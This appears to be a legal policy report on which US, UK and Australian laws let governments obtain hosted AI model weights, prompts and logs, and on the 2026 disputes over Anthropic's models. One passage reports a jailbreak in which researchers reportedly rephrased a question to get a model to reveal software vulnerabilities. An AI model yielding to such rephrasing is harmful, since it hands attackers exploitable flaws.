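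In Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS runs the accounts that contain the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* states that the Act does not apply to records held by a party to the communication, and AWS is the intended recipient when a developer delivers a model to it for Bedrock.

The weights are then probably the host's own business property for this purpose, even if the developer still owns the copyright and trade secrets. In Microsoft's bank analogy from the Irish email case, weights in rented storage are like the contents of a safe deposit box, while weights in the catalogue are more like the bank's own records.

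This weakens the developer's position, because a grand jury can subpoena a company's own records without showing probable cause and, as in the Bank of Nova Scotia cases, can reach records kept abroad. The American host might therefore have to produce its Frankfurt copy even though section 2713 does not apply. The host could ask a court to cancel the subpoena as unreasonable or oppressive, and the commercial value of the weights would be a strong argument for at least restricting who could handle them.

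The answer can depend on who runs the service. For some Claude models in Microsoft's Foundry catalogue, Anthropic runs the service on Azure machines. Anthropic is then a customer of Microsoft's computing service, and its weights look more like the French developer's uploaded file. Someone choosing Claude might not notice any difference between Foundry and Bedrock.

### A weight file on the developer's own machines

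A developer that keeps its weights in its own data centre is not holding them for a customer. Running a chatbot may well make it a covered provider, but that only brings its users' conversations and records within the Act, and these don't include the weights.

Prosecutors would have to use an ordinary search warrant or subpoena. American judges cannot use an ordinary warrant to authorise a search of a data centre in Norway, but a subpoena can require a company under US jurisdiction to produce what it controls there. Prosecutors can also ask the Norwegian government for help. The question will rarely matter for American developers, since they almost certainly have a copy of their weights in the United States. Neither the CLOUD Act nor a US subpoena would reach a European developer that operates only in Europe, on its own machines.

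Longterm Wiki's claim is therefore often right about the result for American companies, since the government can usually get the file through some legal process, but the CLOUD Act is not always the source of that power. This matters because the Act's rules for contents would usually lead to a warrant, while a subpoena for the company's own property has a much lower standard.

### When weights could be evidence

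Even if the Act covers a weight file, prosecutors need a reason to collect it. Swire and Daskal stress that a warrant requires probable cause tying the evidence sought to a specific crime. Officers can also seize the fruits of a crime, such as stolen goods, and the instruments used to commit it. Most weight files are not evidence, fruits or instruments of a crime.

The theft of a model is the clearest exception. If an engineer copies an employer's weights into a private cloud account, the copy is both evidence and a fruit of the crime. Investigators could compare it with the original, which the employer would presumably provide. If the copy is exact, they can compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files, and the host might not need to hand over the weights. If the thief has trained the model further, the hashes will no longer match, and experts would have a stronger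 case for examining the weights themselves. This could affect a foreign developer that prosecutors suspect of building its product on a stolen American model.

An export investigation could also justify a warrant if export law restricts the model, because a copy in a prohibited buyer's account would be direct evidence of the offence. If the suspected crime is instead the illegal supply of chips, purchase records, machine identifiers and usage logs would be more useful than the weights, which would prove little about where the chips came from.

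Crimes involving an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending messages or running code, are harder. Investigators would normally start with the agent's instructions and logs, which show what it did and who told it to. They might need the model's weights if the defendant claimed that the model had malfunctioned, or if someone had fine-tuned it to commit fraud. In the second case, the fine-tuned model could be an instrument of the crime.

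A warrant for such a variant could expose another company's property. If the variant is a small file of adjustments, the host can hand it over without the base model. But if it is a complete set of weights, investigators would get something close to the developer's closed model, even though the developer isn't a suspect. A judge could instead require the host to run tests for investigators, or limit who may use the copy. But someone would have to tell the judge about the problem, because prosecutors normally apply for warrants without the other side present.

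A warrant for a model's weights requires probable cause linking them to a crime, and wanting the model's abilities is not enough. If an American agency learned that a French model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, a judge should still refuse a warrant without that link. According to a note in the U.S. Code, nothing in the 1986 law authorizes intelligence activity. Agencies that want to use or direct a model have to rely on other powers.

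Swire and Daskal also reject the fear that the government could use the CLOUD Act to steal foreign trade secrets for American companies. They quote a Justice Department statement that the United States supports an international norm against such theft and that American law punishes it with up to ten years in prison. This is only moderately reassuring, since the norm concerns theft for commercial advantage and would not clearly cover a government that wanted a model for its own military. The evidence requirement is a better safeguard because a judge applies it before anyone serves the warrant.

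That safeguard is weaker when a company holds its own weights, because the weights need only be relevant to a grand jury's investigation. A genuine investigation could also give the government a working copy of a model that it wanted for other reasons. Section 2703 does not limit what investigators may do with material they receive, so a developer would have to rely on the terms of the warrant or ask a court for a protective order.

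### Prompts and outputs

Prompts fit the definitions more easily than weights do. Pfefferkorn points out that courts have accepted for over 20 years that data passing between a visitor and a website is an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. Courts have disagreed more about what counts as contents, but search queries and information typed into online forms have qualified. Pfefferkorn concludes that prompts and responses are both contents, and it is hard to see why a question to a chatbot should get less protection than the same question to a search engine.

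The AI company's status is less certain. Someone who types into ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, which would make OpenAI a party to the communication and put its copy outside the Act. The website cases do not fully answer this objection, because a website's traffic can be a communication without its owner being a provider. A better answer is that a chatbot company processes what its users send and offers this service to the public, which is close to the definition of a remote computing service. Lawyers on a panel summarised by Perkins Coie agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of covered provider. Brookings lists OpenAI with Google, Meta and Verizon as companies covered by the 1986 law.

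Section 2703(b) also applies only if a remote computing service holds the contents solely for storage or processing. A company that trains new models on its users' chats may not meet this condition, because it uses the chats for more than the service each user asked for. Human review for abuse is a less clear case, since a host can argue that it is part of running the service safely. On a strict reading, Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, where human review is a condition of access, might fit section 2703(b) less well than a model whose prompts AWS only processes.

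Courts have sometimes read the Act's protections narrowly, as a California appeals court did in a July 2024 decision about when providers may disclose user content. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argued that the decision upset a decades-old understanding. If a court ruled that chats were outside the Act, section 2713 would not apply to them either. An AI company that kept its European users' chats only in Europe could then revive the argument Microsoft made about the emails in Dublin. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, notes that the same provider definitions shape intelligence surveillance law and international agreements on evidence, so such a ruling would also have effects outside criminal cases.

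For Americans, the Constitution may require a warrant regardless of what the Act's definitions cover. The traditional obstacle is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes how the Supreme Court limited this doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In that case, the government had used a court order under the Stored Communications Act to obtain 127 days of a defendant's phone location records.

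The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. It held by 6 to 3 that police conduct a search when they obtain even a short period of location data from a technology company, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The police had used a geofence warrant, which demands data on phones that were near a certain place at a certain time.

Chats can reveal more about a person than a brief location record, so *Chatrie* strengthens the case for protecting them. It does not settle the matter, because it concerned location data. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that it would not resolve the issue for AI, partly because many lower courts had read the 2018 decision narrowly. The panel summarised by Perkins Coie warned that people might have a weaker privacy claim when a chatbot passes their data to plug-ins and other agents.

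In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in its civil case with the *New York Times*. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, he reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest in their chats than in wiretapped phone calls because they had voluntarily disclosed the chats to OpenAI. That reasoning looks less secure after *Chatrie*, although a newspaper seeking evidence in a lawsuit is in a different position from the police.

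### Logs and keys

A log can contain both contents and records. Its account, session and payment details are subscriber information, while the choice of model and the number of words processed in each request are probably other customer records. The full text of prompts counts as contents, even if the company labels it a log.

Some AI logs are harder to classify. A safety system may record that a prompt probably concerned explosives without keeping the prompt. This label is "information concerning the substance" of the communication, so it is arguably contents. A prosecutor might treat the classifier scores that Anthropic receives from the Azure version of Claude as technical records and seek them with a section 2703(d) order. Anthropic would have a good argument for insisting on a warrant, at least if the scores revealed the subject of the conversation.

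Saved conversation titles, summaries and a chatbot's "memory" of a user should count as contents for the same reason. So should Google's temporary intermediate results, if someone can recover information about the prompt from them.

Encryption keys fit neither category well. A key looks like contents if the customer uploaded it to the host, but more like a record or the host's own property if the host generated it. A warrant would be the safest choice for prosecutors.

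### Orders for chatbot data

Journalists learned of the first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data in October 2025, after a court in Maine unsealed it. Homeland Security investigators had been struggling to identify the administrator of a child exploitation site, according to *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025, *Forbes*). The suspect told an undercover agent how he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the responses. Gizmodo reported that the prompts had nothing to do with the alleged crimes.

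Investigators gave OpenAI these distinctive exchanges and asked for the account behind them. Pfefferkorn (2025) explains in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that they wanted the user's other conversations, names, addresses and payment details. OpenAI apparently provided a spreadsheet in response, and the government arrested a suspect. According to the headline of heise online's *Precedent*, ChatGPT data identified him, but the spreadsheet's contents are not public, so its importance to the investigation is unclear.

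The agent's sworn statement cited the Stored Communications Act as the authority for the warrant. Pfefferkorn infers that the government thinks the Act covers OpenAI, though she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant. A judge's signature on the warrant is not a ruling that the Act covers OpenAI, since nobody was there to argue that it doesn't.

The case also showed that OpenAI can search for an account by what its user typed. This makes possible a "reverse prompt warrant" to identify everyone who had entered a certain prompt. The Maine warrant was much narrower, because only one account was likely to match. Broader demands could grow quickly, as Google's experience suggests. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received, and it eventually changed how it stored location data so that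 it could no longer answer them. OpenAI's policy that requests must identify an account unambiguously gives it a reason to refuse broad reverse warrants, but the policy does not bind courts.

The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, the developer of Grok. That warrant is sealed, so its legal basis is unknown. OpenAI says it discloses content only in response to a warrant or equivalent, while xAI's policy refers more loosely to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Of the two, OpenAI's wording is better for a German company.

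OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. That is very few for a service with around 800 million weekly users by October 2025. The Maine warrant was therefore far from the first government request, although some of the earlier ones may have sought only account details. Pfefferkorn expected the publicity about that warrant to encourage other agencies, but these figures predate it.

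A developer's count also misses requests sent to hosts. Prosecutors who wanted a company's conversations with an OpenAI model on Bedrock would approach AWS or the company, and OpenAI's total would not include the request. Measuring how often governments seek AI conversations would require figures from both developers and hosts, with AI services counted separately from email and storage.

Litigation also affects how many old chats are available. In the *New York Times* case, a court ordered OpenAI to keep content it might otherwise have deleted from consumer ChatGPT and from its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), but the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep specific data from April to September of that year. A prosecutor with a valid warrant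 could seek chats that were kept only because of this copyright lawsuit.

### Classification by asset

"Ordinary process" in the table means a subpoena, or a search warrant for material in the United States. The confidence column refers to the legal category. The table lists a warrant for contents because that is current practice, although the Act sometimes allows access with less than a warrant.

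| Asset | Holder | Likely legal category | Order needed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage or on machines that the developer rents | Host | Customer's contents | Warrant, though prosecutors could try a subpoena with notice | Moderate |
| Weights licensed for the host's catalogue | Host | Host's own property | Ordinary process | Moderate |
| Weights on the developer's own machines | Developer | Developer's own property | Ordinary process | High |
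| Variant that a customer fine-tuned in the host's service | Host | Customer's contents | Warrant | Moderate |
| Training data that a customer uploaded | Host | Customer's contents | Warrant | Fairly high |
| Training data on the developer's own machines | Developer | Developer's own records, unless it consists of users' chats | Ordinary process | Fairly high |
| Prompts and outputs, including full-text logs | Whoever runs the service | Customer's contents | Warrant | Fairly high |
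| Names, session times and payment details | Host or developer | Subscriber details | Subpoena | High |
| Model choice and usage volumes | Host or developer | Other customer records | Section 2703(d) order | Fairly high |
| Safety labels that reveal a prompt's subject | Host or developer | Arguably contents | Warrant is safest | Low |
| Encryption keys in the host's key service | Host | Unclear | Warrant is safest | Low |

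## Other US powers over hosted models

The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations. US officials sometimes want other things from a hosted model, such as intelligence about a foreign government, a version for the armed forces, or an end to its use by foreigners, and a separate law covers each. Neither of the US government's two public disputes with Anthropic in 2026 involved the CLOUD Act or a demand for customers' data.

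### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the calls, emails and internet messages of foreigners abroad. The target must not be a "US person", which mainly means American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and the agencies must reasonably believe that the target is outside the United States. FISA counts companies as persons, so a French AI developer could be a target, as could its chief executive. The agencies must be seeking "foreign intelligence information", which includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American defence or foreign policy, but they don't need to suspect a crime.

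Under section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify once a year what kinds of intelligence they want. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling the results, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government then sends directives to providers, which can challenge them in that court but must keep them secret from their customers. The agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners this way each year, according to Michigan Public (2026).

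In April 2024, Congress renewed section 702 for two years and widened its definition of a provider. The old definition covered phone companies, both kinds of provider defined in the Stored Communications Act, and other communication services with access to messages. A company whose name is still secret had persuaded the surveillance court that it was none of these. Congress responded by adding any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

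A data-centre operator that only rents out machines probably falls within the new category, as does an AI developer that runs a chatbot, so the doubts about the developer's status under the Stored Communications Act hardly matter here. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new category only for the type of company in the secret case, which is some reassurance, but the promise is not in the statute.

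The two-year renewal of Section 702 ended on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then, according to The Washington Times (2026), by about six more weeks. The House had voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The authority lapsed on 12 June.

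Collection continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets the agencies use it until it expires. The expiry date is 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Providers must still comply until then. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse.

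Members of Congress disagree about whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, and about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. The defence bill question was still open on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The warrant dispute has become more heated since the press reported a secret ruling in which the surveillance court criticised the agencies. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the agencies had used filtering tools to look through Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The proposed warrant would protect Americans, so foreign customers have little to gain from it.

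Section 702 clearly covers prompts and outputs if a foreign user is a target. Whether it covers weights is less certain. The statute lets agencies acquire foreign intelligence information with a provider's help and does not limit this to messages between people, so a file in a target's storage account could qualify. If a foreign developer had built a model for its country's army and kept the weights with an American host, an agency would have a fairly strong case for taking them. The case for taking the weights of a French company's commercial chatbot would be weaker. A 2022 executive order also prohibits agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, but allows them to do so to protect national security.

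This reading has not been tested in public, and may never be, because the directives are secret. But section 702 is probably a more serious threat to a foreign developer's closed weights than the CLOUD Act, since no judge has to find a link between the file and a crime. The agencies may not use it to obtain GPT or Claude themselves, because OpenAI and Anthropic are US persons, whom it bars them from targeting.

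### National security letters

The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. Under section 2709 of title 18, a senior FBI official certifies in writing that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The provider must hand over a customer's name, address, length of service and certain billing records. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2008 that the FBI could not use the section to demand anything else.

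The FBI therefore cannot use a letter to obtain weights, prompts or outputs. A letter could help it identify who is behind an account, and agents could then seek the conversations under another law. Section 2709 also mentions only communication services, not remote computing services, so a host that only rents out storage might have grounds to refuse.

The FBI can forbid a provider to reveal a national security letter if an official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation or someone's safety. A provider that objects can make the FBI justify the gag order in court. Otherwise, the FBI reviews the order after three years and when the investigation closes. This is still better for the customer than section 702, under which secrecy is open-ended.

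### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using special "Claude Gov" models in March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's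 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and stop the government and its partners from working with it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Security Management reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

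Anthropic refused. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He and Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth did not carry out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Some accounts say the Act was invoked, but the court's chronology records only a warning that the department might use it.

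Read literally, the contractor ban would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between doing business with the Pentagon and with Anthropic, because all three are defence contractors that sell access to Claude. A customer in Frankfurt could then have lost access to the model.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain law. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic in this way. She treated Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence that he did not really consider the company a saboteur. Since nobody had used the Act, she did not need to decide whether it could have forced Anthropic to comply. The government was expected to fight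 the ruling, according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether the Act can force delivery of a model

Lawyers' answers depend on whether the government demands the existing model without contractual limits on its use or orders the company to retrain the model without its built-in safety limits. Dodge, an expert interviewed in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, called both "without precedent". He said the government has never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe.

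The government would have a better argument for the first demand. Anthropic was already selling it Claude Gov, so an order would only change the terms, and the president's power to allocate goods and services is worded very broadly. But presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, according to a Syracuse law professor cited in an analysis published by Lawfare and LawAI, and the law firm Jones Walker also calls it largely untested.

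The regulations on priority orders give a developer two further arguments. A company may normally reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have used the first against a demand for unrestricted use. The second would help any developer that sells access to a model but not its weights. But the Commerce Department can override both, so they would probably delay a determined government more than stop it.

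An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend. The government would be asking for a new product and for months of work by the company's researchers, who might argue that the Constitution protects their choices about the model's output. An order to surrender the weights permanently would look more like confiscation. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

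In Anthropic's case, the government may not have needed the file. The department was using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partner platforms, and the court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used the model there or enforce its terms by technical means. The two sides were arguing about permission, and perhaps about how Anthropic should train future versions.

If a future administration wanted the weights, it could send its order to the host instead of the developer. The host would have less reason to resist, because the Act protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with an order. It is unclear whether a court would treat another company's closed weights as something the host "supplies".

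In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report who held the weights of their most powerful models and how they protected those weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models, which it had just released. The requirement covered foreign nationals abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

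The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had taken the result to the White House (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). Amazon is one of Anthropic's hosts and biggest investors, and also sells rival models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

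Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different account. It said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter agreeing that this was a normal ability for a model that writes secure code. They had good reason to object, since defenders use the same ability to find flaws in their own software. But neither they nor the government published enough for an outsider to judge how dangerous this jailbreak was.

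On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but it did not mention Fable 5. By mid-July, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls on both models as temporary. Fable 5 is available again, as its listing in Amazon's Bedrock catalogue shows.

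Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review. A single department was therefore able to take a very widely used product off the market in an evening.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send these letters privately and without public consultation, and has done so fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. This letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

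The letter relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, requires a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for denying access to Canadian programmers, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide ban on these grounds unprecedented.

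A bigger difficulty for Commerce is that its rules cover exports, and someone who uses Claude over the internet receives only its answers, not the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

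Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares an AI model to ordinary software, whose machine-readable version is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Commerce could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers (distillation), but the essay finds this unconvincing because the possibility of laborious copying does not trigger the rule for other software.

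The government has a more promising theory. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Claude explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might itself be an export. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo.

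Export law fits model weights much better, because anyone who receives them has the technology itself. Commerce's argument was therefore strongest for the foreign employees who work directly with Anthropic's weights. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of some closed models on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary chatbot users, but it would greatly affect hosts. If an American host needed a licence to copy a model's weights to Frankfurt, the US government could decide which countries have a local copy. So even the version of the June order most likely to survive in court would affect European customers who want their prompts processed in Europe.

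Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it built its platform, and argues that Commerce exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so Legion has to show that the department acted wholly outside its authority or violated the Constitution. Because Fable 5 is available again, the government can also argue that the case is moot. The dispute could then end without a ruling on the main question, as the one over the emails in Dublin did.

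### What foreign customers lost

The June letter did not require Anthropic to disclose any prompts. A German company using Fable 5 would have lost the model that evening even if it had stored its logs in Frankfurt, kept its own encryption keys and bought from a European reseller. Those measures protect data from disclosure but do not keep a service running. The company would have been unaffected only if it had been using another model, such as one whose weights it had downloaded to its own machines.

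*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or a contractual remedy. It concludes that access to the most capable models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disputes that the incident was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the government acted over a suspected security flaw and American users lost the models too.

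Whatever the motive, the effect would have been the same for a hospital in Lyon whose software had stopped working. When the restrictions eased, the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were a group of US companies and agencies that run or defend critical infrastructure, while foreign customers had to wait. The risk is therefore a practical one for European buyers, some of whom now consider it when they choose a cloud provider.

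The power to cut off access may also affect how much data the government can obtain. In this episode, Anthropic defended Fable's safety by citing its 30-day retention rule for the model. Such a rule may help persuade officials to keep a powerful model available, but it also leaves more conversations for a prosecutor or an intelligence agency to demand.

### The powers compared

| Power | Legal test | Judge's role | Secrecy | What it yields |
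|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Foreign target believed to be abroad; foreign intelligence purpose | Approves the programme yearly, but not each target | Provider may not tell the customer | Prompts, outputs and records; possibly a foreign developer's stored weights |
| National security letter | FBI certifies relevance to a terrorism or spying investigation | None unless the provider objects or the FBI seeks enforcement | FBI can impose a gag order | Name, address, length of service and some billing records |
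| Defense Production Act order | Government considers the order necessary for national defence | None beforehand; possible review afterwards | No general secrecy rule | Priority service; delivery of weights is untested |
| Supply-chain designation | Secretary of War finds a risk of sabotage by an adversary | Review afterwards; Judge Lin ruled Anthropic's designation unlawful | Public in Anthropic's case | No data; excludes a supplier from defence work |
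| Export-control letter | For the June letter, risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | None beforehand; limited review afterwards | Sent privately; the press published Anthropic's | No data; restricts use of a model or transfer of its weights |

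## What other governments can demand from cloud hosts

An American host with machines or customers in London is subject to both British and American authorities, but US law limits what it may give the British. The Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government, even when the suspect, the victim and the crime are all foreign. Salgado (2025), in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, told a House subcommittee that violating such "blocking statutes" can be a felony. Foreign police have therefore had to ask the US government for help and wait for it.

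This barrier does not stop a provider from giving a foreign government subscriber details. It probably does not cover model weights in the host's own catalogue, which are not a customer's communications. It also restricts only what the provider discloses, so it does not stop officials from entering a data centre and taking a machine.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act separates the power to obtain data from the power to make a company able to supply it. The police and intelligence agencies need an interception warrant to read someone's messages. A minister issues the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve it. The grounds are national security, serious crime and, where national security is also at stake, the country's economic well-being. The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator includes companies that help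 people create, manage or store communications, so it covers cloud hosts and very probably chatbot providers.

Weights would be easier to obtain with an equipment interference warrant, which authorises officials to break into a machine or requires someone else to do it for them. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* allows such warrants for obtaining communications, data about equipment or "any other information". A weight file is information, so officials would not need to show that it is also a communication. Section 702 bars American agencies from targeting OpenAI or Anthropic, but the British Act has no such rule. An agency would still have to show that it needed the file for a permitted purpose and that taking it was proportionate, which would be hard if it could simply buy access to the model.

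A technical capability notice requires a company to keep or build the ability to give access to data. The UK Home Secretary issues it, and a Judicial Commissioner reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate. It can require a company to remove encryption that the company itself applied. Under section 253, a notice can go to companies outside the United Kingdom and require them to act there. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that recipients are not allowed to reveal that they have received one. Officials still need a warrant to obtain any data.

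Capability notices could undo some of the retention settings described earlier. AWS keeps no prompts by default when a customer uses Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, so an ordinary order for last month's conversations would produce nothing. A British notice could require AWS to maintain the ability to copy a customer's prompts as they arrive, in case a warrant names that customer.

Since 2024, the Home Secretary has also been able to require a company, without a judge's approval, to give advance notice of changes that could affect surveillance, such as stronger encryption, shorter retention periods or the end of a service. Salgado argues that, combined with capability notices, this power gives the Home Office something close to a veto over how American companies improve their products. That slightly overstates it, since a capability notice still needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval, but a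 host planning to encrypt its AI logs might well hesitate if it expected opposition.

### The Apple case

In January 2025, the Home Office served a capability notice on Apple. With Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting, only the user can decrypt most of the data they store in iCloud. The press reported the notice in February, and Apple withdrew the setting from the UK. In March, Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

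The tribunal first worked from "assumed facts" so that it could discuss the law without confirming that the notice existed. On these facts, the notice required Apple to maintain a capability to disclose data from its cloud backup service and to remove electronic protection "where practicable". According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, the duty applied to iCloud users worldwide, including those who had never turned on the extra protection. The notice did not permit bulk surveillance.

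In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, which press accounts described as limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

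On 19 November 2026, the three judges hearing the case ruled that the government could not go on refusing to confirm the notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The Home Secretary had failed to show that confirmation would damage national security, according to a summary by Crane (2026) from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides. The government had already departed from its own policy by authorising briefings to newspapers and by letting Apple brief American officials. Two members of Congress told the tribunal, however, that Apple could talk to the Attorney General and the Vice President but not, in any detail, to Congress.

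The contents of the notice remain secret for now, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two of Apple's five arguments are especially important for cloud hosts. Apple argues that the power does not extend to interception outside the UK, and that the government cannot use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The tribunal can hear both arguments in public, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists the other three as inadequate consultation, disproportionate interference with human rights and discrimination against Apple. It also reports Apple's claim that it never implemented the order.

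If Apple wins on the first point, a British notice could not make AWS build an interception capability in Frankfurt or Virginia. If it wins on the second, hosts could more safely offer storage that they cannot decrypt. If it loses on both, any host with British customers would have to assume that the Home Office can order changes to its systems worldwide. The case also shows how long customers may wait for official confirmation of a notice. Newspapers reported this one after one month, but it took 22 months for the government to lose its argument that the notice's existence could not be officially known.

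### Australia

Australia passed its industry assistance law in December 2018, clearly influenced by British practice. The law applies to almost any company whose electronic service has at least one user in Australia. Agencies can ask for voluntary help. The head of an intelligence or police agency can also issue a technical assistance notice, which compels help the company can already give. To make a company build something new, the Attorney-General must issue a technical capability notice with the communications minister's agreement.

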